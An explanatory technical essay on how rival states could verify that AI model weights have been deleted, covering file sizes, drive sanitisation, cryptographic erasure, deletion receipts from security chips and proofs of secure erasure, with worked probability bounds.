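# Proofs of secure erasure and certified deletion applied to AI model weights

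## What it means to delete a model

A proof of erasure is evidence that a computer no longer holds certain data, in a form that another party can check. Such proofs would matter if two rival states or companies agreed to retire AI models that each had built. Each side would switch off its model and announce that it had destroyed it. Each would also want proof that the other had destroyed its model, since a side that secretly kept its model would gain an advantage over the side that complied.

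Parties that distrust each other have little reason to accept an announcement that a model has been deleted. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that some governments will see a strategic benefit in breaking an agreement on AI. They therefore want such agreements to rest on verification mechanisms, which are processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make a similar case, using the example of a rule that powerful models be widely deployed only after a risk assessment. Such checks mostly concern what computers are doing. Verifying that a model has been retired is harder in one respect, because the evidence has to show that something is absent. Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*,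 argue that disarmament rules for AI should apply to model weights and training history rather than to hardware. Under such a rule, a state's compliance could depend on whether it had deleted a single file.

### The weights and their size

California's law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The largest language models have trillions of weights. To run a model, a computer loads the weights and combines them with the user's input, layer after layer, under the direction of a relatively short program. Anyone who has the weights and that program can use the model without the training data or the machines that trained it. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, anyone with enough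 hardware could download, adapt and run it (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*).

While a model is idle, its weights sit on a drive as an ordinary file or set of files. On Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, *leviathan-19t* describes a file in the common safetensors format as 8 bytes, followed by a header that lists the blocks of numbers, and then the numbers themselves. Nothing in that layout ties the file to one machine. Hugging Face's page for one such file, *K2 / model-00003-of-00027.safetensors*, gives its name, its size of 4.86 GB and its SHA-256 fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. An ordinary copy command can duplicate this file, and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

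The size of the file in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. An example model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each occupies 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). Developers often quantise a model, which means rounding its parameters to a lower precision, to save space with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits per parameter, the example model shrinks to 500 gigabytes (GB).

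Published models are of the same order of magnitude in size. Hugging Face's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 TB. A file listing on Hugging Face shows the weights split into 96 pieces, most of them about 17 GB. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2, has the same parameter count as the example model, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured its repository at 958.52 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter. A usable copy can be much smaller than the developer's own file. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* offers a heavily compressed version of 594 GB, 62% smaller than the original.

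| Model and format | Parameters | File size | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model at 16 bits | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 16 |
| Example model at 4 bits | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 4 |
| Kimi K2 as published | 1 trillion | 959 GB | about 7.7 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | about 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 compressed by Unsloth | 2.8 trillion | 594 GB | about 1.7 |

Kimi K3 is useful here only as a reference for model size. Its weights are already on machines that Moonshot does not control, so Moonshot could not retire the model by promising to delete it. Deletion agreements make sense for models whose developers have kept the weights private.

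By the standards of a data centre, 2 TB is not much. It fits on a single portable drive, and a network link of 400 gigabits per second could carry it in 40 seconds. Samdorey gives that as the regular link speed in *Memory Wipes*, an account of erasure tests by the firm Amodo Design. But 2 TB is much larger than the parts of memory that an erasure procedure cannot reach, such as the space that the erasing software itself occupies. With a minimal operating system, samdorey expects those parts to total less than 1 gibibyte (slightly more than 1 GB). One gibibyte is about 0.05% of the example model at 16 bits and about 0.2% at 4 bits. The model's size therefore helps a party show that one server is empty, but it gives little help in showing that no drive left the building.

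### Prover, verifier and three claims about deletion

The prover is the party that holds the hardware and claims to have erased it. The verifier is the party the prover must convince. In the agreement between two rivals, each side is the prover for its own model and the verifier for the other's.

The prover and the verifier may each be very large. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes in the worst case that the prover is a government colluding with all of its domestic companies. A proof from one company would then be little evidence that a ministry doesn't have a copy on one of its own drives. The paper makes the same assumption about the verifier and adds that the verifier may want to steal the prover's secrets, including the weights. This rules out some obvious methods, such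 as letting inspectors take the file away to confirm which model they are watching the prover destroy, because that would create another copy.

People who talk about "deleting a model" may mean any of three things:

- **The device no longer holds the file.** This is device erasure, and it concerns one identified drive, server or memory chip. The claim is only as wide as the list of devices. If a prover empties the drives of a server one at a time, it can shift the file from drive to drive ahead of the wipe, which is why samdorey requires that all the storage in a system be wiped together.
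- **Forensic examination cannot recover the file.** Ordinary deletion on a computer usually removes the entry that records where a file lies and leaves the contents in place until something else overwrites them. A specialist who reads the storage medium directly may then get the file back. This claim can also hold while the file is still there, as when a drive contains an encrypted file and every copy of the key is gone.
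- **The prover has no usable copy anywhere.** This is complete deletion. It covers every device, including those that the verifier has never heard of.

Suppose that on Monday an engineer copies the example model to a portable drive and locks the drive in a safe at another site. On Wednesday the verifier's inspectors arrive, and the prover overwrites every drive in the server that ran the model. The inspectors take the server's drives to a laboratory, which finds no trace of the weights. The weights can no longer be recovered from the server, but the prover can use the copy to have the model running again by the weekend. The laboratory's results would have been the same if nobody had made a copy, so they cannot rule one out.

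Complete deletion is the claim that matters most between two rivals, and they need to define the word "usable" in it carefully when they draft their agreement. Training usually leaves checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during the run, and a late one may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Compressed versions like Unsloth's differ from the original in almost every byte, so a search for the original's SHA-256 fingerprint would miss them. A prover could therefore destroy the file named in the agreement and keep another that does the same work. One of the possible treaty rules Cankaya lists would require developers to register all checkpoints by cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the contents without disclosing them. The verifier would then at least know which files the prover admits to having.

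Deleting a model is different from machine unlearning, which removes or weakens particular information in a model that stays in use. Unlearning can, for example, update the model's parameters to reduce the influence of certain training data, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes. The doubt about unlearning is that the model may still reveal the information. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) report in *Forgotten, or just hidden* that changed questions and strategic prompts can expose a gap between apparent and real forgetting. With deletion, the doubt is whether any copy of the model survives.

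### The covert adversary

How strong a proof must be depends on how much risk the prover is willing to take. Cryptographers have long used two models of a dishonest party. A semi-honest adversary follows the procedure but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees. A malicious adversary may depart from the procedure in any way. Protection against malicious adversaries is much stronger, but often too inefficient for anyone to use.

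In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell proposed an adversary model in between. A covert adversary is willing to cheat only if it expects to escape detection. They had in mind businesses, governments and diplomats, who cannot be presumed honest but would be embarrassed and lose reputation if caught. Two states under a treaty fit this description fairly well, at least while both want the treaty to last.

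Aumann and Lindell's definition includes a deterrence factor ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. A protocol has deterrence ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, so with ε = 1/2 a cheater may escape detection up to half the time. Their own protocol, which lets two parties compute a joint result from private inputs, starts at 1/2 and reaches 9/10 with a moderate loss of efficiency. The probability of detection has to be conditional on an attempt to cheat, because a party that cheats in one run out of a hundred can be detected only in that run, and no protocol could promise to expose it in half of all runs. The protocol may also accuse a party only if that party cheated.

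Cankaya carries the idea over to AI treaties as a simple inequality. If *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost to the cheat of exposure and *G* the expected gain from cheating, then the treaty deters when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

If a state valued a secretly kept model at 10 and the loss from exposure at 50, any chance of detection above one in five would be enough to deter it. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to estimate, but the inequality shows why an imperfect check can be worth having. The technical check determines only *p*, the chance of detection, while the loss from exposure depends on how the other side would respond.

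Repeated checks make an offence more likely to be caught. If each of twenty independent checks has a 10% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Cankaya relies on this for monitoring, where a state that runs forbidden computations day after day has to stay hidden every time. Repetition helps the verifier less when the prover has kept a copy of a model. The prover has to copy the file only once, and if the drive is then stored in a safe, later checks have nothing to detect until somebody uses the copy or talks about it.

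Deterrence also weakens if a cheat can plausibly blame the equipment. When a server returns one wrong value during an erasure check, the verifier can't tell from that value whether a memory chip is faulty or the owner held something back. Excusing every anomaly lowers *p*, but Cankaya expects the agreement to collapse under false alarms if the verifier treats every anomaly as a breach. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a failed check and how much the prover must disclose at each stage.

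Four kinds of scheme can give a verifier evidence of erasure. Sanitisation clears a drive or destroys the encryption key needed to read it. A proof of secure erasure shows that data chosen by the verifier fills a device's memory, leaving no room for anything else. In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, which could include erasure software. Quantum certified deletion encrypts a message so that its recipient can later produce a certificate that the message can no longer be recovered, even by someone who has the key.

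## Erasing drives and destroying encryption keys

Organisations sanitise old drives before retiring them so that nobody can recover the data. These methods work equally well on drives that hold model weights, but they were designed for owners who want their data gone, such as a hospital selling its old drives. A state that has promised to retire a model might prefer that the weights stay recoverable.

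### From deletion to shredding

Ordinary deletion can leave nearly all of a file on the drive. In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues recovered up to 91% of the contents of files deleted this way from solid-state drives, and 99% from a USB drive.

Overwriting replaces a drive's contents. A magnetic disk stores each bit in a tiny magnetised region of a platter, and a new write magnetises that region again. Experts have disagreed about whether traces of the old magnetisation remain readable. Hao, Clarke and Zorzo, in *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability*, repeat an older conclusion that no number of overwriting passes is enough against an attacker with advanced microscopes. Wei and colleagues, who had worked closely with several government agencies, knew of no public demonstration of bulk recovery from an overwritten disk.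 For model weights, the concern is bulk recovery, because scattered fragments of a 2 TB file would not give anyone a working model. A more practical problem is that ordinary writes may no longer reach bad blocks, which the drive has retired from use.

Most drives also have built-in erase commands. The drive's firmware, the software that controls the drive, carries out these commands and can reach areas that the computer cannot address.

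Physical methods act on the drive itself. A degausser applies a magnetic field strong enough to wipe a magnetic disk. Degaussing doesn't erase flash memory, which stores data as electric charge. When Wei and colleagues degaussed seven flash chips, all the data survived. A shredder cuts a drive into pieces but leaves the bits on each piece intact, so its effectiveness depends on how small the pieces are and how densely they store data.

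### Why flash drives are harder to clear

Solid-state drives store data in flash chips, where writing can only turn a 1 into a 0. Turning a 0 back into a 1 requires erasing a whole block, which contains many separately written pages, typically 64 to 256 in the chips of 2011. When the computer overwrites a piece of data, the drive therefore writes the new version to an empty page elsewhere and updates an internal map, known as the flash translation layer. The computer can then read only the new version, but the old one stays on its page until the drive erases that block.

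Wei and colleagues put 1,000 small files on a drive, took it apart and found up to 16 stale copies of some of them. The drives they tested also contained 6 to 25% more flash than advertised, because a drive needs spare room to move data around and replace worn cells. In the same proportions, an 8 TB drive would have between 480 GB and 2 TB of extra space that the computer cannot address directly, and the upper figure is enough to hold the example model at 16 bits.

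In normal use, that space fills with fragments, and a whole model is unlikely to end up there by accident. But a prover who can alter the firmware could put one there deliberately and make the drive still appear empty. The verifier cannot rule this out with ordinary read commands, because the firmware controls what they return.

To find out what erasure left behind, Wei and colleagues bypassed the firmware. They filled each drive with a recognisable pattern, an 88-byte fingerprint with its own serial number and checksum. They then ran the erasure method, dismantled the drive and read the chips directly through their pins. The reading equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200. They tried the standard built-in erase command on 12 drives:

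| Result of the built-in erase command | Drives |
|---|---|
| Erased the data | 4 |
| Worked only if the firmware had recently been reset; otherwise reported failure | 2 |
| Reported success and left all the data in place | 1 |
| Drive encrypted its data, so nobody could check the result | 1 |
| Drive did not support the command | 4 |

On the drive that falsely reported success, a computer could still open the file system as if nothing had happened.

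Overwriting the entire drive worked better but was not reliable. Two passes were usually enough, but one drive still held about 1 GB of the original data after twenty passes. Every method tested for overwriting only a single file failed. Writing pseudorandom data over the file, a common technique, left as much as 76% of it recoverable.

These drives are now obsolete, and their failure rates are weak evidence about the drives in a modern data centre. However, modern drives still have a flash translation layer and spare capacity. The study also showed that a drive can report success when it has erased nothing, which is a harder problem for a verifier than a reported failure.

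### What the NIST guidelines ask for

The main American reference on sanitisation is Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. It sorts methods by the attacker they are meant to defeat.

*Clearing* a drive overwrites everything the user can address, which stops someone who reads the drive through its normal connection. *Purging* it makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, while leaving the drive potentially reusable. *Destroying* it meets the same laboratory standard and leaves the drive unable to store anything again. In the public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that a nation state has such a laboratory, so clearing is not enough between rival states.

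The draft also warns that flash drives may hold data in places that overwriting cannot reach, and advises against the old practice of overwriting many times. Connolly, in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, a guide published by the erasure-software firm Blancco, quotes the final edition as saying that purging is preferred to clearing whenever possible. Destruction is recommended for drives that hold highly sensitive data and will leave the organisation. For details of each technique, the edition refers readers to IEEE 2883, a separate engineering standard, or to the US National Security Agency's specifications.

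The draft calls for fairly light checks after an erasure. Staff confirm that the erasing tool finished, look for errors and judge whether the result is good enough for the data involved. They have to sample the drive's contents only if their organisation requires it. They then fill in a certificate with the drive's serial number, the method, the tool and the name of the person who checked. Chandramouli and Hibbard acknowledge that built-in erase commands require trust in the vendor. An owner disposing of its own drives can reasonably accept that, but a foreign inspector would also have to trust the prover, which has held the drive for years.

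### Destroying the key instead of the data

Cryptographic erasure avoids the search for leftover copies by making sure that every copy on the drive is unreadable without a key. Many drives now encrypt everything by default. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The drive generates a random key, commonly 128 or 256 bits long, and stores it in a protected area.
2. The drive encrypts all incoming data with this key before writing anything to its chips, and decrypts the data when the computer asks for it.
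3. When the owner gives the erase command, the drive destroys the key, for example by overwriting it.
4. The encrypted data, or ciphertext, stays on the chips, but nobody can decrypt it.

The security of key destruction depends on the number of possible keys. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. An attacker would do better to look for a flaw in the encryption or a surviving copy of the key.

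For the example model, this means erasing 16 or 32 bytes instead of 2 TB, which takes a fraction of a second. Stale pages and spare blocks no longer matter, because they too contain only ciphertext.

Cryptographic erasure works only if no unencrypted data was ever written to the drive and no copy of the key survives, including backups and copies held by a third party. Chandramouli and Hibbard rule it out if the owner turned on encryption after storing sensitive data on the drive, or does not know whether this happened. Many drives encrypt the data key with a second key and destroy only that second key, so an old copy of either may be enough to undo the erasure.

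A cheating prover can easily break the second condition. A 256-bit key is 64 hexadecimal characters, which fit on a slip of paper. Anyone who keeps the slip and can access the ciphertext can restore the entire model. If the drive were overwritten instead, the prover would have to hide a 2 TB copy elsewhere. The prover may not even need the key, because a self-encrypting drive decrypts data for any authorised user. An engineer who could load the model could also have copied it, unless the system released the key only after checking what software the receiving hardware was running.

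A verifier should therefore ask for the ciphertext to be erased as well. Wei and colleagues describe a hybrid scheme called SAFE, in which the drive destroys the key and then erases every block of flash. An inspector can then dismantle the drive and confirm that the blocks are blank. If a drive only deletes its key, the inspector can't confirm the deletion this way, because the ciphertext looks the same whether or not the key still exists. Connolly also notes that NIST cautions in its final edition that quantum computers and other advances may one day make cryptographic erasure insufficient for data that stays sensitive for a long time.

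### The one-bit answer

With overwriting tools, erase commands and key deletion, the user tells the system to delete, and the system reports success or failure. Hao and colleagues call this a one-bit-return protocol, because the reply carries a single bit of information. The user has to trust that reply, which may be unwise given the drive that reported success with its file system intact.

Moving the key into a security chip does not by itself let the owner verify that the key has been deleted. The chip's tamper-resistant casing protects the key from thieves, but it also stops the owner from inspecting the software inside. Hao and colleagues compare these chips to the paperless voting machines that many American states used in the early 2000s. Voters could not check the totals those machines produced, and several states eventually abandoned them. Designers of later voting systems had the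 machines produce mathematical proofs alongside their totals, and Hao and colleagues wanted chips to provide similar proofs of deletion.

### A deletion receipt from a security chip

The protocol uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be combined by a kind of addition. Adding together *d* copies of a publicly known point *G* gives *D* = *d*·*G*. Computing *D* from *d* is easy, but recovering *d* from *D* is infeasible when *d* is large, so *d* can serve as a private key and *D* as the matching public key. Each chip has a separate signing key, created in the factory, whose public half the manufacturer publishes.

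**Creating a key.** The chip generates a random *d*, keeps it inside and outputs *D*.

**Encrypting.** The chip generates a second random number *e* and computes *Q* = *e*·*G* and *S* = *d*·*Q*. It derives encryption keys from *S*, encrypts the data and discards *e*. The ciphertext and *Q* go on an ordinary drive. To decrypt the data later, the chip needs *d* to recompute *S*.

To run an audit, the user picks a ciphertext and asks the chip to reveal its *S*. With *S*, the user can derive the same keys and check the ciphertext byte by byte. The chip must also prove that this *S* equals *d*·*Q*, without revealing *d*.

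**Deleting.** The chip overwrites *d* and returns a signed statement that it has deleted the private key belonging to *D*.

The audit guards against a chip that compresses the data before encrypting it and uses the space saved to hide a copy of the encryption key, itself encrypted with a second key known to an intelligence agency. The ciphertext would have the right length and decrypt normally, but deleting *d* would not stop the agency from reading the data.

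The proof inside the audit is a standard one, due to Chaum and Pedersen. The chip generates a random number *s* and outputs *A* = *s*·*G* and *B* = *s*·*Q*. It then receives a random challenge *c* and answers with *t* = *s* + *c*·*d*, reduced modulo the size of the group. The user accepts if

*t*·*G* = *A* + *c*·*D* and *t*·*Q* = *B* + *c*·*S*.

Both equations hold if the same *d* links *G* to *D* and *Q* to *S*. A chip that supplied a false *S* could pass at most one of the roughly 2²⁵⁶ possible challenges on the curve that Hao and colleagues used. The random *s* masks *d* in the answer. In their version, the chip computes the challenge by hashing the other values, so no live exchange is needed.

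Deletion has no comparable proof, and Hao and colleagues do not claim that the signed statement shows *d* is gone. The statement is meant to make a failure to delete provable. If *d* ever turns up, anyone can check that *d*·*G* equals *D* and use the signed statement to show that the chip did not delete *d* as promised. The owner could then claim compensation from the manufacturer.

Hao and colleagues built a prototype on a smart card with a 5 MHz processor. Deleting a key took 0.73 seconds and an audit took 10.8 seconds, but decrypting one kilobyte took about 2 seconds. At that rate, decrypting the example model would take more than 120 years. They expected a high-end security module to run several hundred times faster, but decryption would still take months. A practical system would have to encrypt the weights outside the chip and use the chip only to protect the file's key. That key would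 then exist outside the chip whenever the model was in use.

Hao and colleagues' method still requires some trust. They assume that breaking into the chip costs more than the data is worth, which seems doubtful for a model that was very expensive to train. They also assume that the manufacturer sells the same chip to everyone and has not altered one for a particular customer. They exclude the case of a user who secretly keeps an unencrypted copy, on the grounds that this trivially defeats every cryptographic deletion method.

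These limits are sensible for an ordinary customer, who wants the data gone. Under a treaty, however, the chip's user is the prover, and the verifier fears that it will keep a secret copy. The audit also gives the prover a convenient way to cheat. By auditing every ciphertext before deletion, it could collect all the keys it needs to decrypt the weights afterwards. The signed statement would not expose this, because *d* never leaves the chip. A prover that did extract *d* would have no reason to publish it. The receipt therefore adds little to the chance of detection in the deterrence inequality unless somebody leaks the key.

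Later designs try to prevent the user from ever getting readable data. *Provable Co-Owned Data Deletion with Zero-Residuals and Verifiability in Multi-Cloud Environment* combines keys held in cloud security modules with protected processor areas, so that computation leaves no local copies, and then overwrites the encrypted data. This moves much of the trust from the user to the hardware.

### Destroying drives under observation

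If the two sides can agree on which drives held the weights, the surest way to erase the weights is to destroy those drives while inspectors watch. Nobody has to trust the firmware or a status message. The inspectors also don't need to read the drives, so the prover can keep the weights secret from them.

The inspectors would first match each drive's serial number against an inventory, then keep the drive in sight from the server rack to the furnace, since a label is easy to move to another drive. They would also want to examine the remains. Chandramouli and Hibbard list disintegration, incineration and melting among the suitable techniques, but advise against shredding or pulverising for all but the least sensitive data. As storage gets denser, a fragment of the same size holds more data. The largest flash chip Wei and colleagues examined in 2011 already held 16 GB. Bending a drive or shooting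 a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read.

The cost depends heavily on how many drives are on the list. If a data centre had 10,000 drives of 8 TB each and replacements cost $100 per terabyte, new drives would cost $8 million. A supervised line destroying one drive a minute would take about 21 eight-hour days. These figures are assumed, and flash prices vary a good deal, but a company that can afford to train a leading model could afford to replace the drives.

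The other data on those drives may be the bigger problem. A working data centre stores customer records, software and other models, and its owner will want to move these to new drives before the old ones go into the furnace. Someone could copy the weights during the transfer, renamed or encrypted to hide them among thousands of legitimate files. Either inspectors would have to supervise the transfer as closely as the destruction, or the owner would have to give up everything on the drives.

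The inventory also needs checking. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that if an organisation loses track of its storage before the drives reach the place of destruction, its certificates show only that particular drives were sanitised. To know whether any drives are missing, it needs records from the day each one arrived. A verifier that first sees the inventory on the day of destruction must trust the prover that the list is complete.

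## Filling a device's memory with the verifier's random data

In a proof of secure erasure (PoSE), the verifier sends a device as much random data as its memory can hold, then checks that the device can still reproduce all of it. The verifier does not have to trust a status message, and the process does not destroy the hardware.

### Clearing malware from sensors

In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, Perito and Tsudik (2010) wanted owners to be able to remove malware from cheap embedded devices, such as the wireless sensors used in power and water networks, and then safely install new software. These devices have no security chip to report on their software. Earlier methods asked the device for a checksum of its own program, but attackers could defeat some of them by compressing the program, putting malware in the space saved, and unpacking the program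 whenever the checksum needed it. Perito and Tsudik sought to leave no memory where malware could remain, without trying to detect it.

Their basic protocol has four messages:

1. The verifier sends *n* random bits, where *n* is the size of the device's writable memory, and the device stores them.
2. The device reads the bits back and returns all of them.
3. The verifier sends the new software.
4. The device confirms that it has arrived.

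The first two messages make up the proof of erasure. The short routines that receive and return the data are stored in read-only memory, where malware cannot change them.

Returning all the data is slow, so Perito and Tsudik had the device return a short checksum instead. An ordinary checksum would be insecure, because the device could update it as each piece of data arrived, discard the piece, and return the right checksum with the malware still in place. They therefore used a message authentication code, a checksum whose result depends on a key. The key is the last part of the random data and is at least 128 bits long. The device cannot start the calculation until the key arrives, so it has to keep everything that came before.

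On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds and the fastest checksum took another 28. To avoid sending new software separately, Perito and Tsudik also proposed that the verifier encrypt it and send the ciphertext instead of random data, since the ciphertext looks random to anyone without the key. After the check, the verifier releases the key and the device decrypts the software in place.

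The protocol assumes that nobody has modified the hardware, because a device with an extra memory chip could hold both the filler and the malware. This assumption is reasonable for a utility cleaning its own sensors, but not for a prover under a treaty. A large solid-state drive, for example, could store all the filler it was sent and still hold the example model in its spare flash. The verifier therefore has to establish the true size of the memory separately.

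### Why random data leaves no room

A cheating device might try to compress the filler. If the verifier sent 80 GB of zeros, the device could record "80 GB of zeros" and use the rest of its memory for something else. Random data has no pattern to exploit, and a counting argument shows that no compression method can reliably shorten it.

A device might try to free up *s* bits by storing the verifier's *n*-bit random string in only *n* − *s* bits. The string is equally likely to be any of 2^*n* strings, but *n* − *s* bits of memory have only 2^(*n* − *s*) states. The device needs a different state for each string it can recover exactly, so the chance that it can recover the one it received is at most 1 in 2^*s*. For a saving of just 100 bits, that is less than 1 in 10³⁰. More computing power doesn't help, because the limit comes from the number of states.

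Perito and Tsudik's security argument for the keyed checksum relies on this fact and on the key arriving late. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, object that Perito and Tsudik argue informally and do not specify what properties the checksum must have.

Perito and Tsudik also considered checking only a sample of the memory. In their example, a sensor with 5,120 blocks of 128 bytes has failed to store 51 of them, or about 1%. If the verifier checks 512 random blocks, it catches the device with probability 1 − (1 − 51/5,120)⁵¹², which is about 99.4%. The paper's figure of 99.94% appears to be a slip. Sampling works because the device doesn't know in advance which blocks the verifier will check.

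### Timed requests for random blocks

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, developed this kind of sampling into a protocol with a full security proof. They call it unconditional because the proof does not assume that any calculation is hard. It treats the memory as *m* blocks of *w* bits each and works as follows:

1. **Filling.** The verifier sends *m* × *w* random bits, and the device stores them.
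2. **Requests.** The verifier picks a block number at random, sends it to the device and times the reply. The device looks up the block and returns it. They repeat this *r* times, with a new random choice each time.
3. **Decision.** The verifier accepts if all *r* blocks are correct and every reply arrived within a time limit.

The verifier can secretly choose the *r* block numbers before it starts sending, and store only those blocks instead of the whole filler.

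The program that runs the protocol has to stay in memory, but it can be small. Gil-Pons and colleagues measured it at 312 to 416 bytes on three microcontrollers. With 71 requests over Bluetooth, the full procedure took 6.8 seconds for 2 KB of memory on two of the devices and 29.7 seconds for 8 KB on the third.

The protocol by Bursuc and colleagues shows that the device's usable memory is full of filler. They distinguish it from tools for permanent data destruction because it is not designed to stop a laboratory from finding physical traces of the earlier data.

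### The counting argument

If a cheater wants to keep *y* bits of its own data, *M* = *mw* − *y* bits are left for the filler. The proof allows for an accomplice with unlimited computing power, who sees the whole filler and writes whatever will help the cheater most into those *M* bits. The device must answer requests using only those *M* bits.

The first step is to count the possible answer strings. Once the accomplice has set the *M* bits, the device has one fixed answer to each of the *m* possible requests. (We can ignore random answers, because the device would do at least as well by always using its best choice.) Joined in order, these answers form a string as long as the filler. The *M* bits have 2^*M* possible settings, so there are at most 2^*M* such strings.

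**Step 2: count the fillers close to each answer string.** The device gives fewer than *k* wrong answers only if its answer string differs from the filler in fewer than *k* blocks. Each of the *m* blocks either differs or does not, so there are at most 2^*m* ways to choose which blocks differ. At most *k* − 1 blocks differ, and each can take fewer than 2^*w* values. So at most 2^(*m* + *w*(*k* − 1)) fillers are this close to any one answer string.

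**Step 3.** Across all the answer strings, the device can make fewer than *k* errors for at most 2^(*M* + *m* + *w*(*k* − 1)) fillers. The verifier chose from 2^(*mw*) = 2^(*M* + *y*) fillers, so the chance that it chose one of these is at most 2^(*m* + *w*(*k* − 1) − *y*).

**Step 4.** Let *k* be the largest whole number for which *m* + *wk* is at most *y*. The chance in step 3 is then at most 1 in 2^*w*. Apart from that chance, the device has the wrong answer for at least *k* blocks, whatever the accomplice writes.

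**Step 5.** The verifier repeats the random request *r* times. Each request hits a wrong block with probability at least *k*/*m*, so the device passes all *r* requests with probability at most (1 − *k*/*m*)^*r*. Rewriting the *M* bits between requests does not help the accomplice, because Step 4 holds for every possible setting of those bits and earlier requests reveal nothing about the next one.

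The *k* in step 4 equals ⌈(*y* − *m* − *w* + 1)/*w*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Bursuc and colleagues state the result as their Corollary 1. If *y* is at least *m* + *w*, the cheater passes with probability at most

(1 − ⌈(*y* − *m* − *w* + 1)/*w*⌉ / *m*)^*r* + *m*(*m* + 1)/2^*w*.

The first term is the chance that none of the requests hits a wrong block. The second is the chance that the verifier picks a filler that happens to help the cheater. The second term is larger than the 1/2^*w* in step 4 because Bursuc and colleagues count slightly differently, but both values are negligible at *w* = 256.

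For large memories, the bound on the share of blocks that must be wrong is about the share of memory that the cheater hides, minus 1/*w*. The 1/*w* comes from the factor of 2^*m* in step 2, which in effect gives the cheater one free bit per block. If *y* is smaller than *m* + *w*, the proof guarantees only that at least one block is almost certainly wrong. If only one block in billions is wrong, random requests are unlikely to find it.

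### How many requests a verifier needs

An 80 GB memory divided into 256-bit blocks has 2.5 billion blocks. If a cheater hides 8 GB, or 10% of the memory, subtracting 1/256 (about 0.39%) leaves 9.61% of the blocks wrong. The cheater's chance of surviving 100 requests is then at most 0.9039¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. A cheater who left out a tenth of the blocks would survive with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000, so the bound is close to what a real cheater could achieve.

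The example model is harder to detect in a large system. Its 2 TB are only 0.4% of the 500 TB that samdorey gives for a rack of AI servers. With 256-bit blocks, the proof's guarantee is 0.39 percentage points lower than the true share of wrong blocks, which leaves less than 0.01%. The verifier would then need about 147,000 requests to reduce the cheater's chance of passing to one in a million. With 4,096-bit blocks, the guarantee is only 0.024 points lower, and about 3,700 requests are enough.

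| Memory | Hidden data | Block size | Blocks wrong, at least | Requests | Chance of passing, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB | 8 GB | 256 bits | 9.61% | 100 | 4 in 100,000 |
| 500 TB | 2 TB | 256 bits | 0.0094% | 147,000 | 1 in a million |
| 500 TB | 2 TB | 4,096 bits | 0.376% | 3,700 | 1 in a million |
| 500 TB | 500 GB | 4,096 bits | 0.076% | 18,300 | 1 in a million |

The last row shows the example model at 4 bits per parameter. The model takes up 0.1% of the memory, so with 256-bit blocks the bound would give the verifier no useful assurance.

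The penalty for small blocks comes from a rough step in the proof, not from a known attack. If only 0.4% of the blocks differ, there are about 2^(0.04*m*) ways to choose them, far fewer than the 2^*m* allowed in step 2. Using the smaller number reduces the requirement for 256-bit blocks to about 3,600 requests. Using larger blocks is still easier, because the published bound then applies unchanged.

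A verifier facing a covert adversary could accept much weaker evidence. In the earlier deterrence example, any chance of detection above one in five was enough. About 60 requests for 4,096-bit blocks would achieve that against a hidden 2 TB file. But extra requests add little work, so the verifier has little reason to stop at 60. The 3,700 blocks it would have to keep for the stricter test come to less than 2 MB. Most of the time is spent sending the filler, which takes nearly three hours for 500 TB at 400 gigabits per second, unless the device computes the filler itself from a short seed.

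### Help from another machine

All these figures depend on the device answering each request from its own memory. In Perito and Tsudik's protocol, an infected sensor could forward the random data to a nearby laptop, which would store it, compute the checksum and send back the answer. The sensor would then pass the test without erasing anything. It would have plenty of time to do this, because an honest sensor needs at least 28 seconds to compute the checksum.

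Perito and Tsudik therefore assumed that the device communicates only with the verifier during the protocol, which is called the isolation assumption. They suggested that the verifier could enforce it by jamming the sensor's radio. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objected that attackers can get around jamming and that jamming may be illegal on some radio bands. The verifier could instead put the device in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. To isolate a server, the verifier would also have to account for every network cable.

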